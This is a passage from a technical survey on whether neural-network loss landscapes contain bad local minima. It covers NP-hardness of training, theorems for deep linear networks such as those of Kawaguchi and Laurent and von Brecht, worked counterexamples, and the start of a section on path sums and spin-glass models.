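# Do Neural-Network Loss Landscapes Have Bad Local Minima? What the Analyses of 2016 to 2018 Established

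## What a bad local minimum is and why the question was asked

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on a set of examples. For almost every network with more than one layer, the loss is not convex, meaning its graph is not a single bowl. A search that only goes downhill may therefore stop at a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss but the loss is still far above its lowest value. Researchers had worried about this since the 1980s. Between 2016 and 2018 they published theorems that rule out bad local minima for certain simplified networks, and others that show they exist in close relatives of those networks.

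Most of these theorems concern feedforward networks, in which the input passes through a sequence of layers and never returns to an earlier one. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. Training also adjusts the offsets, so they count as weights here. A network with two layers of weights computes f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁), and a deeper one repeats the pattern. Each entry of an intermediate result is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Common choices of φ are the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network without activation functions is a linear network.

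Write θ for all the weights together. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the squared loss is

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ)‖².

With the examples fixed, F depends only on the weights, and this function is the loss landscape. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F is the gradient and η a small step size. Practitioners mostly use the stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Both are local searches, because each step depends only on the slope at the current point.

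A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. A global minimum has a loss no higher than that of any other point. A local minimum has a loss no higher than that of any point in some neighbourhood around it, and it is strict if its loss is lower than that of every other point nearby. A bad local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than that of a global minimum. It is also called "spurious", "poor" or "sub-optimal". A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

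The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, often tells these cases apart, since its eigenvalues give the curvature in each direction. If all of them are positive at a critical point, the point is a strict local minimum. If one is negative, there is a way down. If the smallest is exactly zero the Hessian settles nothing, and that case causes much of the trouble in what follows. A strict saddle, in the terminology of Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, is a critical point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. (Their definition takes in local maxima too; the term here covers only saddle points.)

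How useful a theorem is also depends on whether it concerns the empirical loss or the population loss. The loss above is the empirical loss, an average over a finite training set. Many proofs instead use the population loss, the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs, because it is smoother and sometimes has a closed formula. For smooth losses and enough data, the two landscapes resemble each other. For losses with kinks they can differ, as Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) showed in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*. Their simplest illustration is the function −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But however large n is, c is positive half the time, and then c|t| outweighs t² close to zero and makes zero a local minimum. They also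 studied a problem that amounts to fitting one neuron with a squaring activation under absolute error. Its population loss has no bad local minima, but in four or more dimensions its empirical loss has one with a probability that stays above 0.136 as the sample grows.

### Two networks small enough to work by hand

A linear network with one neuron and weights v and w, trained on a single example with input 1 and desired output 1, has the loss (vw − 1)². The partial derivatives of the loss are 2w(vw − 1) and 2v(vw − 1). Both are zero on the curve vw = 1, where the loss is 0, and at the origin, where the loss is 1.

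The loss (vw − 1)² is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them. The Hessian at the origin has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2 and the origin is a strict saddle. As t moves away from 0, the loss falls along v = w = t, where it equals (t² − 1)², and rises along v = −w = t, where it equals (t² + 1)². Every local minimum of this landscape is global. None is strict, since each has neighbours on the curve vw = 1 with the same loss.

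Adding a ReLU between the two weights changes the loss to (1 − v·max(0, w))². Where w is positive, the loss is the same as before. Where w is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss is 1 whatever v is. Every point in that half of the plane is therefore a local minimum in the sense defined above, since no nearby point has a lower loss, and it is a bad one, since v = w = 1 gives loss 0. The gradient and Hessian are both zero throughout this region, so a search that relies on them cannot leave it.

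A single-neuron result explains the difference between the two networks. For one neuron and one example with non-zero input and output, the loss (y − vφ(wx))² has no bad local minimum exactly when φ has no local minimum or maximum at height zero. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes this criterion in its survey. The ReLU fails it because it is flat at zero for all negative inputs. A strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid passes. So does the ReLU raised by 0.01, because the weight v then always has a non-zero value to multiply and can change until the output is right. The bad minimum in the ReLU network is therefore real, but a small shift in the activation removes it.

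### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

In the late 1980s there was a good theoretical reason to expect training to fail. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (conference paper 1988, journal article 1992), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights classify a given list of examples without error is NP-complete. A proposed set of weights is easy to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be adapted to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, and nobody knows such a method.

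Blum and Rivest's proof translates set splitting, a problem known to be hard, into a training set. In set splitting, one is given a collection of subsets of some set S and must divide S into two parts so that no subset lies wholly in one part. Blum and Rivest gave each element of S its own input coordinate. The origin is a positive example. Each element becomes a negative example with a 1 only in its own coordinate, and each subset becomes a positive example with 1s in the coordinates of all its members. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a plane that cuts some points off from the origin. If two planes together cut off all the negative points and no positive ones, the elements cut off by each plane form the two parts. No subset can lie inside one part, because a plane that cut off all its members would also cut off the subset's own positive point. Six more points in three extra dimensions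 force the output neuron to combine the planes in this way.

Blum and Rivest's 1988 result covered threshold neurons, which have no useful gradient, and left smooth activations open. Later work closed most of the gap to modern networks. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proved that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when the inputs have just two dimensions and the task is only to decide whether zero error is attainable. This also rules out fast algorithms guaranteed to come within a fixed multiple of the best loss, since any multiple of zero is zero. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places the problem in a class that most researchers think is strictly harder than NP. That result applies to a specially chosen architecture and to exact optima, which practitioners do not need.

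Kawaguchi (2016), whose theorem on linear networks opened the period, blamed worries of this kind for driving many researchers from neural networks to models with convex losses, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. Those who stayed with neural networks devised ways to avoid the traps they expected. By 2014 the fear looked exaggerated. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, treated it as known that plain stochastic gradient descent reached negligible training error on complex tasks.

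Two years later, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network classified all the training images correctly. When they replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings, it still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Since the loss cannot go below zero, a training loss close to zero is close to the global minimum. Gradient descent had therefore avoided any bad local minima in this landscape, even when the labels were random.

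The two bodies of evidence are consistent. The NP-completeness result concerns worst-case training sets and networks with barely enough neurons to fit them. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and at least as many hidden neurons as examples can always fit the examples exactly, provided identical inputs have identical outputs, so Froese and Hertrich exclude this case from their problem. Zhang and colleagues construct a network with 2n + d weights that fits any labels on n points in d dimensions.

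Networks with such spare capacity are called over-parameterised, but authors measure this differently. Some compare the number of weights with the number of examples, while others compare the width of a layer with the number of examples. In teacher-student models, where a fixed network of the same form generates the outputs, they compare the number of neurons in the student with the number in the teacher. In each case, the capacity to fit the data shows only that good weights exist, not that a local search will find them.

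### One hoped-for theorem and three questions

The simplest explanation for the practical success would be that bad local minima do not exist. Many hoped to prove that every local minimum of a neural network's loss is a global minimum. A 1989 theorem had established this for linear networks with one hidden layer, and a 2014 hypothesis, borrowed from statistical physics, held that nearly all high-loss critical points in large networks are saddles. Authors often call such a landscape "benign", but their definitions vary. Wang and colleagues also require every other critical point to be a strict saddle, whereas some authors require only that every bad point have a path out of it along which the loss never rises.

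What the claim would buy is easiest to see from a decomposition that Sun and colleagues use. Let F* be the lowest possible loss, F(θ) the loss where training stopped, and F(θ∞) the loss it would approach if it ran forever. Then

F(θ) − F* = [F(θ) − F(θ∞)] + [F(θ∞) − F*].

If every local minimum is global and the search converges to a local minimum, the second bracket is zero, but the first is unaffected. A theorem about minima therefore does not establish how long training takes, and a counterexample with a bad local minimum does not establish whether training ever reaches it. Whether bad local minima exist, whether gradient descent reaches them, and whether it reaches a good point in reasonable time are three separate questions.

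The one-neuron ReLU example has bad local minima, and we can calculate how often gradient descent reaches them. Starts with negative w fail at once. When w is positive, very small steps keep v² − w² almost constant, so if v is negative and larger in size than w, w shrinks to zero and the neuron dies. If the starting direction is uniformly random, these two groups make up five eighths of all starts. In the linear example, only starts exactly on the line v = −w fail, by running into the saddle, and a random start has probability zero of landing on that line. For larger ReLU networks, the odds of reaching a bad minimum depend on spare capacity. In the teacher-student experiments of *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), training a student as wide as the teacher often ended in bad minima, and adding two neurons to the student nearly removed them.

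Training can take too long even when bad local minima are not the obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which generalise linear networks by letting each layer multiply several inputs together. It proves that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum of the population loss that uses the smallest possible weights for its output is global. Yet these networks can represent parity, the function that tells whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd, and no gradient method of the kind the paper considers learns the whole family of parity functions in a polynomial number of steps. A possible cause is a saddle where the network has learned only an average. Within a small distance r of this saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. With 32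 inputs the exponent is 17, so a gradient method has almost no slope to follow there.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Each theorem applies only to the model it was proved for. Kawaguchi's theorem holds for linear networks of any depth, but these compute only linear functions, and Kawaguchi acknowledges in the abstract that a gap remains between theory and practice. Readers have to check each theorem's activation function, widths, loss, and data assumptions, and whether the loss is empirical or population. Dropping a single condition can reverse the conclusion, as the ReLU example above shows.

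The value of a counterexample depends on how general a claim it refutes. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, find it uninteresting to ask only whether some network has a bad local minimum, since the answer had long been known to be yes. They think a useful example should allow wide layers, smooth activations and generic inputs, because the theorems that rule out bad minima assume these. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, built small data sets with bad minima and saw them as a way to show which assumptions a correct theorem must include.

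Computer-assisted proofs are similar to counterexamples. A program finds a point that looks like a minimum, and rigorous bounds on the rounding error then establish that a true minimum lies nearby. The proof is as certain as any other, but it holds only for the network sizes on which the computation ran.

Experiments use real networks and real data, but they sample only the points that training visits. Goodfellow and colleagues found no serious obstacle on the straight line from the initial to the final weights of their networks, and warned that they had picked networks already known to perform well. Frankle's *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) repeated the test and found the same result on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, but qualitatively different behaviour in modern settings. A run that has stopped improving has not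 necessarily found a minimum of any kind, and Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that their own end points might be saddles that the search had failed to leave.

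## Proofs for linear networks

The most complete theorems against bad local minima concern linear networks. A linear network with L weight matrices and no offsets turns an input x into the output W_L···W₂W₁x. Write d₀ for the number of inputs, d_L for the number of outputs, and d₁ to d_{L−1} for the widths of the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Let the n training inputs be the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs the columns of a matrix Y. Apart from the factor 1/n, which does not move any minimum, the squared loss is

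F(W₁, …, W_L) = ‖W_L···W₁X − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries.

A linear network of any depth computes a linear function of its input, whose matrix R is the product of the weight matrices. The loss ‖RX − Y‖² is convex in R. As a function of the weights, the loss F is generally not convex, because many settings of the weights give the same R. The argument from the two-weight example applies to any network with two weight matrices. The settings (W₂, W₁) and (−W₂, −W₁) give the same function, but the network halfway between them outputs only zeros, so F can be convex only if zero is the best output.

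Narrow layers also cause difficulty because they limit the rank of R, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. This rank cannot exceed r, the width of the narrowest layer (counting input and output). If some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network has a bottleneck and cannot represent every linear map. The matrices it can represent do not form a convex set. For example, when r = 1, the average of two matrices of rank 1 usually has rank 2, so the network cannot represent it.

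### Baldi and Hornik's theorem and conjecture

In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that every local minimum is global when the network has one hidden layer. As Kawaguchi restates their conditions, the input and output have the same size, the hidden layer is narrower than both, the matrices XXᵀ and XYᵀ are invertible, and the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ

has distinct eigenvalues. The typical case is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer.

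The matrix Σ comes from ordinary linear regression. The unrestricted least-squares fit is R* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, its predictions are R*X, and Σ equals (R*X)(R*X)ᵀ. Each eigenvector of Σ is a direction in the output space, and its eigenvalue λ is the total squared size of the predictions along that direction. At every critical point, the network computes the least-squares fit projected onto some set S of these eigenvectors, and the loss is

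‖Y‖² − (the sum of λᵢ over the eigenvectors i in S).

The same formula holds for deeper networks. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) therefore labels each critical point with a string of zeros and ones marking which components the network has kept. The set S can contain at most r eigenvectors, so at the global minimum it contains the r with the largest eigenvalues.

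A network with one hidden neuron and two training examples shows why the other choices are not local minima. The first example has input (1, 0) and desired output (2, 0), and the second has input (0, 1) and desired output (0, 1). The eigenvalues of Σ are 4 and 1, and ‖Y‖² is 5. The loss is 5 if the network outputs only zeros, 4 if it reproduces only the second example, and 1 if it reproduces only the first, which is the global minimum.

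Suppose training reaches the critical point with loss 4. Let W₂ = e(θ) and W₁ = e(θ)ᵀY, where e(θ) is the direction (sin θ, cos θ). These weights give the critical point at θ = 0, and as θ grows, the network's single output direction turns from the second coordinate towards the first. The loss is 5 − (4 sin²θ + cos²θ) = 4 − 3 sin²θ, which falls steadily to 1 as θ reaches 90 degrees. Its second derivative at θ = 0 is −6, so the critical point is a strict saddle. A similar rotation lowers the loss whenever a network keeps an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue and omits one with a larger eigenvalue.

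Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the result extends to any number of hidden layers. In 2012 Baldi and Lu proved the easier half of the conjecture, that the loss is convex in each weight matrix when the others are fixed. This does not settle the question about local minima, because they involve changes to all the matrices at once.

### Kawaguchi's theorem

Kawaguchi proved the rest in 2016. The theorem requires that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the output is no wider than the input, and that Σ has as many distinct eigenvalues as there are outputs. The depth and the hidden widths are arbitrary. Under these conditions:

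1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. There are no bad local minima.
3. Apart from the global minima, all critical points are saddle points, so the loss has no local maxima.
4. At a saddle point where the product of the middle matrices, W_{L−1}···W₂, has rank equal to the smallest hidden width, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

The conditions on the data are mild, because with at least as many examples as input dimensions and some randomness in the measurements, the matrices almost always have full rank and the eigenvalues almost never coincide. The condition that the output be no wider than the input restricts the architecture, but later proofs removed it.

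The fourth conclusion applies differently to shallow and deep networks. A network with one hidden layer has no middle matrices, so their product is by convention the identity matrix, whose rank is the hidden width. The condition therefore always holds, and every saddle point is strict. Kawaguchi also proved that with two or more hidden layers there are always saddle points whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. This made the deep case harder to prove, because a zero gradient and a Hessian without negative eigenvalues are enough to identify a global minimum with one hidden layer but not with more.

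### Saddles without negative curvature

The smallest example has one neuron in each of two hidden layers, weights u, v and w, and a single training example with input 1 and desired output 1. Its loss is

(uvw − 1)² = 1 − 2uvw + u²v²w².

At the origin the loss is 1. The lowest-order non-constant term is −2uvw, which is third-order, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero there and do not identify a descent direction. Along the line u = v = w = t the loss is (t³ − 1)², which is below 1 for small positive t and above 1 for negative t, so the origin is a saddle point.

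In the two-weight network (vw − 1)², the corresponding term is −2vw, which is second-order and gives the Hessian its negative eigenvalue. With L weights, all starting at zero, the output stays zero until every weight has moved, so moving each weight to t changes the loss only at order t to the power L. Moving each weight to t = 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.980 with two weights, to 0.998 with three, and by about two parts in ten billion with ten.

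Some saddles of deep networks are less flat than this. The other critical points of (uvw − 1)² with loss 1 lie on the coordinate axes, where exactly two of the weights are zero. At such a point, say (u, 0, 0), moving v and w together changes the loss by −2uvw to leading order. This change is second-order because u is a fixed non-zero number, so every critical point with loss 1 except the origin is a strict saddle.

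*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) derives the general rule for classifying critical points under Kawaguchi's conditions. If R has rank k at a critical point, the network has kept k eigenvectors of Σ, and the type of critical point is as follows.

| Eigenvectors kept | State of the layers | Kind of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| the r with the largest eigenvalues | any | global minimum |
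| k eigenvectors, but not the k with the largest eigenvalues | any | strict saddle |
| the k with the largest eigenvalues, k below r | not tightened | strict saddle |
| the k with the largest eigenvalues, k below r | tightened | saddle without negative curvature |

A critical point is "tightened" if no two layers, changed together, can add one more eigenvector. The Hessian captures only changes that involve at most two layers at a time. For a pair to add an eigenvector, the remaining layers must be able to carry the new component, so the product of the matrices between the pair and the product of the matrices outside it (joined through XYᵀ) must both have rank above k. The critical point is tightened if, for every pair, at least one of these products has rank exactly k. Three weight matrices of rank k guarantee this, as at the origin of (uvw − 1)², where all three weights have rank 0. A network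 with only two weight matrices has no tightened critical points below rank r.

A linear network with at least three weight matrices has saddles without negative curvature at exactly r values of the loss, one for each k from 0 to r − 1. Achour and colleagues trained a linear network with five weight matrices on random data, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They started some runs near a strict saddle and others near a saddle without negative curvature, always at a distance of about 10% of the size of the saddle's weights. Adam left the strict saddles quickly. Near the others, the loss usually stayed for many epochs (passes through the training data) on a plateau that an observer could have mistaken for a global minimum.

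Weight decay, a commonly used penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, can turn saddles of this kind into local minima. For the three-weight network, the loss becomes (uvw − 1)² + λ(u² + v² + w²), and its Hessian at the origin is 2λ times the identity matrix. The origin is therefore a strict local minimum for every positive λ, and its loss is still 1. With λ = 0.1, setting all three weights to 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.29, so the local minimum at the origin is bad. Kawaguchi's theorem thus does not extend to deep linear networks with weight decay. In the two-weight network, however, the smallest eigenvalue at the origin is 2λ − 2, so the origin remains a saddle as long as λ is below 1. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a closed formula for the critical points of a regularised loss, provided that no hidden layer is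 narrower than both the input and the output. In general, these points form connected sets rather than being isolated.

### A shorter proof through a single matrix

Kawaguchi's proof works through the Hessian of the deep network. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, found a simpler route that compares the deep network with a problem about one matrix:

minimise ‖RX − Y‖² over all matrices R of rank at most r.

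Every matrix of rank at most r can be written as a product of layers with the given widths, so this rank-limited problem and the deep network have the same lowest loss. If every local minimum of the deep network is also a local minimum of the rank-limited problem, depth adds no bad local minima.

The difficulty is that small changes to the weights may not produce every small change to R. Take one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, with W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0), so that R = (0, 0). A small change to the weights gives W₁ = ε and W₂ ≈ (1, δ), where ε and δ are small, so R ≈ (ε, εδ), and its second entry is much smaller than its first. The matrix (0, ε) is just as close to (0, 0), but no small change to the weights produces it. The weights could therefore be at a local minimum while R is not.

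Lu and Kawaguchi remove this difficulty by first moving from any local minimum of the deep network to another with the same loss, where R has the largest possible rank, r. If all the matrices except one, W_k, are held fixed, the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem in W_k, whose solutions form a flat set (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). They show that this set contains a matrix of full rank, and they move W_k a tiny distance towards it, which leaves the loss unchanged. If the new point is close enough to the old one, it is also a local minimum, because it lies inside the neighbourhood where no point has lower loss. Repeating this for the other layers gives R rank r.

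At such a point, small changes to the layers can produce every small change to their product R that keeps its rank within the limit, so R is a local minimum of the rank-limited problem. Lu and Kawaguchi prove the first claim for two matrices with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, and extend it to more matrices by induction.

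The last step is to show that the rank-limited problem has no bad local minima. A change of coordinates removes X and makes the target matrix diagonal. If R is a local minimum, it must be the best approximation to the target among all matrices with the same column space, because the problem is convex once that space is fixed. The same holds for its row space. When the diagonal entries of the target differ, these two conditions imply that R is the target with some of its diagonal entries set to zero. If R keeps a smaller entry and drops a larger one, the rotation from the two-example network above lowers the loss. If R has rank below r, restoring another entry lowers the loss. A local minimum must therefore keep the r largest entries, which makes it global. Equal entries need a little more care but give the same result.

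This proof requires only that X and Y have full row rank. It does not need the condition on the eigenvalues of Σ, and the output may be wider than the input.

### Any convex differentiable loss

The proofs above use the squared loss, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved that for any data and any convex differentiable loss, all local minima are global if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. A classifier meets this condition if every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes.

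For two weight matrices their proof takes a few lines. Let f(R) be the loss as a function of R = W₂W₁, and let G be the matrix of its partial derivatives at R. Since f is convex, R is a global minimum as soon as G = 0. Assume the input is no wider than the output, so that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. (Transposing all the matrices turns the opposite case into this one.) At a local minimum the gradient with respect to each layer is zero, which gives

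W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0.

If the columns of W₁ are independent, GW₁ᵀ = 0 forces G to be zero. If they are not, the rank of W₁ is below the width of the hidden layer, so there is a non-zero vector a with aᵀW₁ = 0. The hidden layer's output then has no component along a for any input. Adding baᵀ to W₂, for any small vector b, leaves R and the loss unchanged. The new weights are therefore also a local minimum and must satisfy (W₂ + baᵀ)ᵀG = 0. Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves abᵀG = 0 for every small b, so G must be zero. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht apply the same idea one layer at a time.

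Differentiability is essential, and their counterexample uses the weights W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0) from the example above. Take the convex function

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1,

whose lowest value is −1, at x = 0 and any y of at least 1. At the chosen weights the output is (0, 0) and f is 0. Nearby weights give an output (x, y) in which |y| is at most half of |x|, so f is at least |x|/2 and never drops below 0. The point is a bad local minimum, although the network satisfies the width condition.

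The kink in |x| creates this local minimum. Lowering f requires a larger y, but near these weights the network can reach y = εδ only by moving x to ε, which adds ε to the loss through |x| for a gain of εδ. If the loss were differentiable, with the same downward slope in y and no slope in x, the move in x would add an amount that shrinks faster than ε, so a small enough ε would lower the loss.

Convexity matters too. Laurent and von Brecht replace f with x² − y², and the same weights are again a local minimum of the two-layer network, even though they correspond to a saddle of the new function at (0, 0).

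### Bottlenecks and the squared loss

Laurent and von Brecht's width condition excludes networks with bottlenecks, including the autoencoders that Baldi and Hornik began with. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Zhang, 2020) showed that, for a given data set and a convex differentiable loss, a deep linear network has a bad local minimum exactly when a two-layer linear network of hidden width r has one, so bottlenecks can be studied in two-layer networks alone.

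Zhang splits the deep network at its narrowest layer into an upper product A and a lower product B. At any local minimum, either the derivative of the loss with respect to AB is zero, which makes the point a global minimum, or both A and B have full rank. In the full-rank case, changing the last weight matrix alone can produce any small change in A, and changing the first alone can produce any small change in B. A bad local minimum of the deep network therefore gives a bad local minimum of the two-layer network with weight matrices A and B.

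An earlier theorem had already ruled out bad local minima in two-layer linear networks with squared loss, without any condition on the data. Zhang's reduction extends it to every depth, so linear networks with squared loss have no bad local minima, whatever their depth, widths, inputs and desired outputs. It makes sense that no condition on X is needed, because if the inputs do not span every direction, the loss does not depend on what the first matrix does in the missing directions, and the problem reduces to one with lower-dimensional inputs. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) treats both the squared-loss result and Laurent and von Brecht's theorem as settled.

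Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, explain why the squared loss is special. They show that, for a smooth convex loss, the product R has full rank r at any bad local minimum of the network, and that the network has bad local minima only if the loss has them on the set of matrices of rank at most r. Without a bottleneck, this set contains every matrix of the right shape, so it is convex and a convex loss has no bad local minima on it. This gives another proof of Laurent and von Brecht's theorem for smooth losses. With a bottleneck, the set is curved, and whether the loss has bad local minima on it depends on both the loss and the shape of the set.

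The squared loss is unusually well suited to the set of matrices of rank at most r. After the change of coordinates in Lu and Kawaguchi's proof, minimising the loss means finding the matrix in this set nearest to a fixed target matrix. If the target has m distinct positive singular values (the stretch factors in its singular value decomposition), the distance has one critical point of rank r for each choice of r of them. Only the critical point that uses the r largest is a local minimum. For m = 3 and r = 1, the three critical points have zero, one and two negative Hessian eigenvalues.

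Trager and colleagues compare this with the distance from a point to a circle, which almost always has two critical points, the nearest point and the farthest. If the circle is stretched into an ellipse, some positions of the point give four critical points, two of them local minima. The set of rank-limited matrices behaves like the circle for the squared loss and like the ellipse for almost any other quadratic measure of distance.

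They tested this with 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1. In each of 2,000 trials they drew a random target matrix and a random linear change of coordinates, which replaces the squared distance with another convex quadratic function. The resulting loss had more than one local minimum in 1,403 trials (about 70%) and four in 33 trials. The computations were numerical and they call the experiment rudimentary, but bad minima are almost certainly common here. The experiment shows that convexity and smoothness are not enough to rule them out when there is a bottleneck. The random losses were not ones that practitioners use, so it does not show how often cross-entropy produces bad minima in a narrow linear classifier.

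A network with a single output has no bad local minima even with other losses, because its R is a single row and so has rank 0 or 1. Trager and colleagues show that for any smooth convex loss, every critical point of such a network either is a global minimum or has R = 0.

The same geometry applies to networks that should ignore certain transformations of their input, such as rotations of an image. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) compares a hard constraint, training on transformed copies of the data, and a penalty as ways to achieve this. The constraint and the transformed data lead to the same critical points, and the penalty leads to more. The paper suggests that none of the three creates bad local minima, since each amounts to minimizing a squared distance over a set of rank-limited matrices.

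### A 2026 proof with explicit paths

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, assume the squared loss and linearly independent input features. They show, without using the Hessian, that a continuous path of decreasing loss leads from every critical point that is not a global minimum to a global minimum.

Their construction starts from the matrices R = PR*, where R* is the least-squares fit and P is an orthogonal projection in the output space. They call this set the critical thalweg, after the geographers' term for the line along the bottom of a valley. Each member is the best fit among all matrices with the same column space, and every critical point of the network has its R in the set. On the thalweg, the loss is ‖Y‖² minus the trace of ΣP, up to a constant factor, so rotating P or raising its rank lowers the loss when it increases this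 trace. The paths first rotate P from eigenvectors with small eigenvalues to ones with large eigenvalues, as in the two-example network, and then raise its rank if the layers are wide enough. Finally, they translate the path for P back into weights.

Lejay and colleagues present their assumption on the inputs as weaker than those of earlier studies, but Zhang's result for the squared loss needs no assumption on the data. Their new contributions are an explicit path from each saddle and a description of how training proceeds. In their experiments, gradient descent quickly approached the thalweg and then followed it downwards, passing by the saddles. They have not yet proved how fast this happens, and they leave networks with mild non-linearities to future work.

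### What linearity removes

All these theorems compare a local minimum with the best that a linear network can do, which may be poor. Suppose the four inputs are (±1, ±1) and the desired output is the product of the two coordinates. The best linear fit outputs zero for every input and has an average squared loss of 1. A linear network of any depth has no bad local minima on this problem, but its global minimum is this useless fit. Four ReLU neurons can fit the data exactly, because x₁x₂ equals (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2 on these inputs and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. Linear networks also never need to be trained in practice, because linear regression gives the unrestricted optimum by formula and a singular value decomposition gives the best fit of limited rank.

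Linearity also rules out the targets that are hard to learn. Furman and colleagues note that deep linear networks cannot represent functions like parity, and that the components of a linear target can be learned independently. In an ordinary network, a later layer may have nothing useful to compute until an earlier layer has found the right feature. Their tree tensor networks can represent functions like parity, but the result about local minima covers only those with the smallest possible weights. For the remaining non-optimal points, they prove that if the network can represent the target, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

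The proofs depend on linearity in their first step, which multiplies all the layers into one matrix R that is the same for every example. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output for an input x is W₂D(x)W₁x, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on x and a 0 for each one that is not. Two examples that activate different neurons pass through different matrices built from the same weights, and D(x) itself changes as W₁ changes, so there is no single matrix in which the loss is convex.

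## Proofs that average out the activation function

The theorems for linear networks do not apply directly to ReLU networks because of the matrices D(x), which record which neurons are active. Two groups of proofs express the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths, then replace these matrices with random numbers.

A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. If every neuron on the path is active, the path adds its input coordinate, multiplied by all the weights along the way, to the output. If any neuron on it is inactive, the path adds nothing. For a network with one output, H weight matrices and no offsets, this gives

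f(x) = Σₚ xₚ · Zₚ · wₚ⁽¹⁾wₚ⁽²⁾···wₚ⁽ᴴ⁾.

Here xₚ is the input coordinate at the start of path p, wₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the path's weight in layer k, and the switch Zₚ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not. The formula is exact. If every switch were 1, it would describe a linear network, so all the non-linearity comes from the switches.

The number of paths is the product of the widths of the input and hidden layers. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 88,500 weights but 7.84 million paths. Many paths therefore share the same weights, inputs and neurons, which makes the sum hard to analyse.

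### From a network to a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, used the path sum to look for a theoretical basis for the hypothesis that nearly all high-loss critical points are saddles. They connected it to the spherical spin glass, a model that physicists use for magnets whose spins are irregularly aligned. The energy of this model is a random polynomial:

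L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X_{i₁…i_H} · w_{i₁}w_{i₂}···w_{i_H}.

Each index runs from 1 to Λ, the coefficients X are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the squares of the Λ weights must average 1. For a network, H is again the number of weight matrices, and Λ is chosen so that Λ^H equals the number of paths.

Getting from the path sum to this polynomial takes seven assumptions.

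| Assumption | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Every path is active with the same probability | Differences between neurons that are nearly always on and neurons that are nearly always off |
| The switches do not depend on the inputs or the weights | The activation function's response to its input |
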